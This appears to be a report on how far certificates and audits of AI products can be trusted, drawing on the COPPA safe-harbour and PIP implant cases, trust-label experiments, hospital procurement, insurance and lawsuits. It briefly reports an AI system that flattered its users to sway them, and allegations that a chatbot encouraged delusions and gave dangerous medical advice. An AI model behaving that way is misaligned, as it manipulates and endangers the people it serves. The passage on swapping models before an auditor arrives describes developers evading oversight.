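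In 2016, New York's attorney general announced that Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart would pay a combined $835,000 after an investigation into illegal tracking on popular children's websites. Hasbro had similar trackers on its sites but paid nothing because it belonged to a safe harbour programme. The next year TRUSTe, which had certified Hasbro's website, paid $100,000 to settle allegations that its checks for trackers had left out most or all of the children's pages on some members' sites.

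The result for children was the same on Hasbro's certified sites as on the uncertified ones. Punishing Hasbro may still seem harsh, because it could say that it had hired an approved certifier and relied on its work. But the attorney general lost a penalty that might have made Hasbro look harder for trackers, and the certifier that had missed them paid less than Mattel did.

The FTC has also been slow to police the programmes. Aristotle International, approved in 2012, was the first to lose its place on the FTC's list, in August 2021, some twenty years after the first approval. FTC staff had warned that it might not be monitoring its members closely enough. The other programmes may have kept their places because they did well or because nobody had checked, and the TRUSTe cases make the second explanation more plausible.

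Outsiders had little chance of checking for themselves. Miniclip, a games company, kept claiming membership of one programme until 2019, four years after the programme expelled it. The FTC changed its rules in 2025 to make programmes publish lists of their members and send the agency more information about how they work. Parents can now use the lists to check a site's membership, but only the FTC can find out whether a programme does its job.

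### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants that surgeons put into roughly 300,000 women around the world. In Europe, the manufacturer of a higher-risk device hires a "notified body", a private organisation authorised by a national government, and needs its certificate to put the CE mark on the product. Europe has no agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that approves each device before sale. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, as its notified body.

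For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). PIP staff hid the industrial silicone before each visit. In those years TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The invoices would have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

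French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. A court later sent PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison. An FDA inspector had visited the factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saline implants in the US, and the agency's warning letter listed at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. The saline implants were a different product, and most of the silicone fraud came later, but the inspector found these problems in a factory whose paperwork satisfied the certifier.

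One of the patients, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A certifier that tests nothing is unlikely to find such evidence. The court left the certifier's liability to national law, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. PIP had also deceived TÜV Rheinland, as the company had always maintained.

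European rules now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples. This is an improvement, though a manufacturer could still cheat for a long time between visits. An AI developer could hide the evidence more easily than PIP did, because swapping one model for another before an auditor arrives takes a few minutes and doesn't require moving drums of silicone.

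In both the COPPA and PIP cases, the government checked the private certifier before approving it and then largely took its word. Nobody routinely repeated the certifier's work, the way engineers in Gujarat repeated the pollution auditors' work. Surgeons' reports of ruptures, which didn't pass through the certifier, exposed PIP. The incident reports required by SB 53 and the RAISE Act could expose problems at frontier developers in the same way, if companies file them honestly. An official who sees three serious incidents at a certified company in one year has good reason to doubt the certificate.

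### How an official can use a certificate

An official who can't treat a certificate as proof can still use it to decide whom to inspect. In an invented example, an agency oversees 100 vendors and can inspect 20 a year. Of the 40 with certificates, 10% are breaking the law, and of the 60 without, 30% are. The agency would expect to catch 4.4 offenders if it chose vendors at random, and 6 if it inspected only uncertified ones.

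But then the agency would never inspect a certified vendor, and the certificate would soon attract vendors that wanted to avoid inspection. The agency could instead send 16 inspectors to uncertified vendors and 4 to certified ones. It would expect to catch slightly fewer offenders, 5.2, but it would begin to learn whether the 10% figure was right. This would take years. With four inspections of certified vendors a year, it would find no offenders among them in about two years out of three, even if the figure was accurate. After five years and 20 such inspections, it should have found about two offenders. If it had found six, it should stop giving the certificate any credit.

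The agency should also ask for the full report, especially the faults the auditor found and the evidence that the vendor fixed them. It should ask whether another auditor had failed the vendor or withdrawn. A refusal to answer or share the report doesn't prove guilt, but it is a reason to inspect that vendor next. Where the agency can legally demand documents, it should do so before the visit and use the visit to check what documents can't show.

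Redactions will make reports on frontier developers less useful to regulators. SB 813 lets verifiers black out trade secrets and security details in the reports they send to the state, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original text for five years. An investigator with the right powers would then know that text was missing and who still had it. Anthropic's legislative framework, released in June 2026 and quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would go further. It would give independent evaluators the developer's unredacted risk report and have them publish a view on whether the redactions were appropriate.

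A false claim of certification is often easier to prove than a fault in the product. An agency may need months of testing and expert witnesses to show that a summariser is unsafe, but it needs only the certificate and a copy of the advertisement to show that a vendor advertised a certificate that had lapsed or covered another product. The FTC's cases against TRUSTe and Miniclip concerned false claims about certification.

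A pass doesn't show that a company obeys the law unless someone has compared the standard with the statute clause by clause. If a law requires incident reports within 72 hours and the standard requires only "a process for reporting incidents", a company could be certified with a process that takes two weeks. The lack of a certificate isn't evidence of a violation either, since a careful startup may have spent the money on nurses instead of certification. When a certified system harms someone, the official should investigate as if the certificate did not exist, because the auditor may have made the same mistake as the company.

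## What a customer can rely on

A hospital can't demand a vendor's files the way an official can, but it can refuse to buy. It should ask its questions before signing, because a vendor that already has the contract has less reason to answer them.

### How certificates enter a purchase

Certificates usually come up first in a buyer's questionnaire, which might ask each vendor whether it meets ISO/IEC 42001. A "yes" can mean several things. For example, MasterControl, which sells quality-management software to life-sciences companies, obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in July 2025. The following January it launched an AI tool on a platform that its technology chief described as "developed in alignment with ISO 42001 standards". The vendor Aguardic points out that this is different from "certified", and that the new tool may or may not fall within the certificate's scope. A buyer can find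 out by asking for the scope statement instead of a yes or no.

In a formal tender, a buyer may require a certificate or award points for one. Requiring a certificate saves the buyer work, but it can shut out small vendors. EU law limits this exclusion in public tenders, where buyers who ask for proof of quality management must accept equivalent certificates. Under a points system, if a certificate earns ten points and measured accuracy earns five, vendors will put their effort into the certificate.

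*Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement* (July 2026), from ForHumanity, a charity that also writes certification schemes, separates evaluating the vendor from evaluating its system. It also recommends that technical experts and procurement staff write the requirements together. A management-system certificate belongs in the vendor evaluation, and a buyer who keeps the two evaluations separate is less likely to treat the certificate as evidence about the product.

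The contract can then turn the certificate into a warranty, a promise the buyer can enforce. "The vendor is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" is a poor warranty, because it would be true even if the certificate covered a different product. A better one names the certificate and the product, and requires the vendor to keep the certificate valid and to report any suspension or change of model within a few days. It also lets the hospital end the contract and get a refund if the vendor fails to do so. Many buyers also require vendors to carry liability insurance, and the insurer will have its own questions for the vendor.

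Good figures on how often buyers ask for AI certificates are hard to find, and most of the claims come from companies with something to sell. FinTech Global's *ISO 42001 becomes new baseline for AI vendor trust* reports that Theta Lake, a compliance-software company, thinks SOC 2 reports and payment-card certificates no longer satisfy financial firms, and that vendors also need ISO/IEC 42001 and the second tier of STAR. In *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes*, A-LIGN, which sells ISO 42001 audits, predicts that buyers will expect the certificate within two years. It says sales teams are getting more questions about AI, but acknowledges that the market hasn't fully caught up.

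Tarry Singh's *the certificate you did not list* reports that 83% of Fortune 500 procurement teams plan to require "alignment" with ISO/IEC 42001 by 2027, a figure it attributes to a 2026 Gartner survey. Even if the figure is accurate, it describes plans rather than purchases, and Singh notes that alignment doesn't always mean a certificate.

There is even less evidence on whether buyers read the reports. The complaint that procurement teams demand a report, receive it and move on is plausible, but nobody has measured how often this happens. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, a study by Thinks Strategy and Insight for the British government, similarly found that most participants needed no further information once they knew a product was certified, though they wanted the issuer to be independent and expert. A hospital's procurement officer has more reason than a member of the public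 to read the report, but probably doesn't have much more time to do so.

### What a label does to trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the Swiss population by age and gender. Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about a real Swiss label for digital services, and then rated the same systems again, assuming the systems had earned the label.

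Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes uses. Willingness to use the AI also rose, and 81% said they would prefer an AI with a label. But the study had no control group. The same people gave both ratings within a 15-minute survey that had just introduced them to the label, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers expected.

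The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Some interviewees noticed that the label lacked a measure of accuracy and warned that it could lead to "blind trust". Only 55% of the survey participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, fixed the main weakness by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. Their three experiments had 128, 232 and 846 participants, and the label raised trust in all of them. In the largest, which drew on a representative British sample, people rated the competence of a labelled system at 5.06 out of 7, compared with 4.27 for the same system without a label. The label worked about as well for hiring as for music. One of the smaller experiments found that a label listing seven principles raised trust more than a plain one.

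People who had seen a labelled system also rated an unlabelled one as less competent, at 3.92 instead of 4.21. A careful vendor without a certificate could therefore lose customers simply because a rival has one. The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of a label, though, because participants were told that the other systems had "not received a certification label", which real vendors don't advertise.

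All the systems in these experiments were fictional, so nobody could have checked whether the labelled one was better. The results show that labels can raise trust, which is why vendors want them, but they provide no evidence that the trust is deserved.

Labels don't always persuade customers. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Telling them that an agency had certified the adviser, or that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences, had almost no effect on their trust. Learning whether the investment had succeeded mattered much more. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, found that seals generally made no difference except to people who trusted the institution that issued them. A label's effect seems to depend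 partly on its issuer's reputation, so a weak scheme from a well-known issuer could be more persuasive than a strict scheme from an unknown one.

Certification's effects after people start using a system matter more to a hospital than its effects beforehand. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a 2026 experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they used it, certification raised their average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered their vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how well the system had performed, and a certified system that performed badly disappointed them more than an uncertified one did. Certification also helped people using an unreliable system by making them more likely to follow its advice when the advice was right.

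Even a small loss of vigilance could cancel out an improvement in the product. Suppose a program leaves the allergy out of 100 summaries a year, and doctors notice 80 of these omissions. If a badge makes the doctors slightly less careful and they notice only 70, they miss 30 instead of 20. The certified program would then have to make a third fewer omissions than an uncertified one to leave patients equally safe. These figures are invented, but a hospital could measure its own.

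People's ratings also don't reliably predict what they will do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people interacted with an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Warnings about this reduced their trust in the system by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

Specific information may help buyers more than a badge. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, simulated a market in which people chose over ten rounds whether to hand a task to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. When participants could see each system's accuracy, they avoided most of the bad ones, even though they couldn't see the quality of its data. The improvement offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it shrank when bad systems dominated the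 market.

Participants who saw both accuracy and data quality still delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues conclude that simple, enforceable disclosure may work better than full reports. For the hospital, an error rate on the certificate would probably be more useful than a longer list of principles.

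### The hospital's purchase in full

Suppose the vendor now offers the hospital an assistant that summarises patient records and answers doctors' questions about them. The vendor wrote the software, but the underlying model belongs to a frontier developer. The sales page shows four badges, all genuine and current.

| Badge | What the assessor examined | What the hospital still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
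| Model developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the developer manages the AI activities in scope | Whether the model copes with medical records, and which version the vendor uses |
| Vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the vendor manages the AI activities in scope | Whether the assistant is in scope, and how often it omits an allergy |
| Vendor's SOC 2 report | The vendor's security controls | Whether the companies that supply the vendor protect the records too |
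| Vendor's AIUC-1 certificate | The controls and test results of a named agent | Whether that agent had the same tools and handled similar records |

The most serious fault could lie between the vendor and the model developer. Suppose the model can read only so much text at once, so the vendor's software shortens long records before sending them. One patient's record runs to 400 pages, and the penicillin allergy, on page 380, is cut. The model summarises what it receives perfectly, but the summary doesn't mention the allergy. The developer's auditor had no reason to look at the vendor's software. The vendor's ISO auditor checked that the company manages its risks, but didn't check where the software cuts a record. The patient could therefore be given penicillin even if all four certificates are accurate.

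The SOC 2 report may leave a similar gap because auditors often exclude the controls of a vendor's own suppliers, a practice known as the carve-out method. If the vendor sends patient records to the model developer, the hospital needs the developer's report as well. SOC 2 reports also list controls that the customer must operate, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave. The auditor's opinion assumes that the hospital operates these controls, so a hospital that never reads the list may be relying on protection that isn't in place.

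The two companies' timetables also don't match. The developer might retire a model in May and give the vendor 60 days to move to its successor, while the vendor's next audit isn't until November. The hospital can partly protect itself by requiring notice of every model change and repeating its own tests before the new version reaches the wards.

Desai wants buyers to know who performed an assessment, whether they had the right expertise, and what they examined and excluded. For this purchase, the hospital should put these questions to the vendor in writing:

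- **Scope:** Does the certificate name this assistant? If it names only "AI software development", the vendor should show that the auditor looked at the assistant.
- **Version:** Which versions of the model and the vendor's software did the auditor test, and which ones will the hospital get?
- **Exclusions:** Which suppliers, tools and kinds of record, such as handwritten notes, did the auditor leave out?
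- **Findings:** What did the auditor find wrong, and what evidence shows that the vendor fixed it? The hospital should ask for the full report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.
- **Payment:** Who chose and paid the auditor, and does the auditor sell the vendor anything else? The vendor almost certainly paid, so the second half of this question is more revealing.
- **Expiry:** When does the certificate end, and has anyone suspended it? The hospital should check with the certifier rather than rely on the vendor's copy.

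For SOC 2, the hospital should also check whether the report is Type I, which covers the design of the controls on one date, or Type II, which covers how they worked over a period. If the period ended months ago, the vendor may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since. The vendor writes that letter itself, so it is a self-assessment.

Good answers would let the hospital rely on the SOC 2 report for much of its security review, which could save weeks of work. The hospital would still have to test for missing allergies itself. If staff run 300 records with known allergies through the assistant and it omits none, they can be about 95% confident that it omits allergies from fewer than 1% of similar records. The sample should include handwritten pages and some very long records.

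The test should include the doctors too. According to OwnYourAI's summary of an interview study with 15 experts and 15 lay users, the experts thought certification in medicine should assess the doctor and the AI together. The hospital could deliberately leave details out of some practice summaries and count how many of the omissions the doctors catch. A vendor's certificate can't include this number, because it depends on the hospital's own staff.

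### Insurers

An insurer has a stronger reason than most customers to find out whether a certificate shows that a vendor is careful, because it loses money if it charges a careless vendor too little to cover the claims.

State of AI's *The AI Insurance Application Playbook*, an anonymous guide for insurance buyers, reports that underwriters now ask companies which AI tools they use, how people oversee them and what the board hears about them. Companies that can't answer may get less cover or none. Insurers can also add a standard AI exclusion written by Verisk, a company that supplies policy wording. The "ISO" in the form's name stands for Insurance Services Office, not the standards body in Geneva. A vendor could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a liability policy that excludes the harm the hospital fears, so the hospital should ask to see the policy's exclusions as well as its limit.

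There is little evidence yet that insurance premiums depend on certification. State of AI gives analysts' projections of a 10–20% discount for companies with documented AI governance, but these aren't prices insurers have charged, and documented governance doesn't require a certificate. Even a real discount of that size might not cover the cost of an audit, since a vendor with a $100,000 annual premium would save $10,000 to $20,000 a year. AIUC sells insurance for agents it has certified, but because it issues the certificates itself, its prices aren't an independent judgment of the certificates' value.

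Insurers also lack the claims data to set a discount. If an insurer covered 200 certified vendors and 200 uncertified ones, and 2% of the certified vendors and 3% of the others made a claim each year, it would see about four claims from the first group and six from the second. It would need roughly ten years of such results to be reasonably sure the difference wasn't luck, and by then the products and the standard would have changed.

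Some insurers test the product instead. Since 2025 the startup Armilla has offered insurance, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that pays out if an AI system's performance falls far below the level measured at the start. Such a test is closer to what the hospital needs than a management certificate, because the insurer loses money if its measurement is wrong.

Unlike a single hospital, an insurer also has to worry about many vendors failing at once. If it covers 150 vendors that use the same model, one fault could produce 150 claims in the same week. Certifying each vendor separately doesn't reduce that risk, even if every vendor is well run, so an insurer might care more about which model a vendor uses than about which certificate it holds.

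### When a badge is false or out of date

If a hospital learns in June that its AI vendor's certificate expired in March, whether it has a contract claim depends on what the vendor promised. The expiry is not a breach if the vendor stated only that it held a certificate on the day it signed. Many contracts also provide that only their written terms count, which can make it hard to rely on a certification badge from the vendor's sales page.

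Even with a good warranty, the hospital has to show that the lapse caused it a loss. Vendors also commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the hospital pays $80,000 a year and a missed allergy costs it $2 million, such a cap would leave it $1.92 million short. The hospital should therefore try to negotiate a higher cap for false statements about safety, and a right to cancel without proving a loss.

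The hospital will find it harder to recover money from anyone else. It usually has no contract with the model developer, and the auditor worked for the vendor. SOC 2 reports restrict who may rely on them, and American courts differ on when an outsider can sue over a careless report.

Laws against deceptive practices don't depend on the contract. In the US, the FTC can act against false claims, but a hospital can't sue under the FTC Act. Many states let customers sue under similar state laws, though some of those laws protect only consumers. In the EU, displaying a trust mark without authorisation is automatically an unfair practice, but that rule covers sales to consumers, so it wouldn't help a hospital.

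One American case closely resembles the hospital's. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold several Texas hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled the hospitals. In September 2024 the company settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty. It agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to tell customers about the product's limits.

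A hospital could hardly have checked that figure itself. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, it would have had to review about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. A vendor that advertises such a rate should be able to provide a study of that size, and a buyer can ask for it before signing.

States have since brought much larger cases over general claims of safety. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. The states still have to prove their allegations, and OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

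An outside audit could help either side in a case like this. A company could use a favourable report to show that it had grounds for its claims, while a report of unfixed faults would help show that the company knew its claims were unfounded. But such cases offer customers little protection when they buy. The Texas settlement came after hospitals had started using the software, and it did not require the company to refund them.
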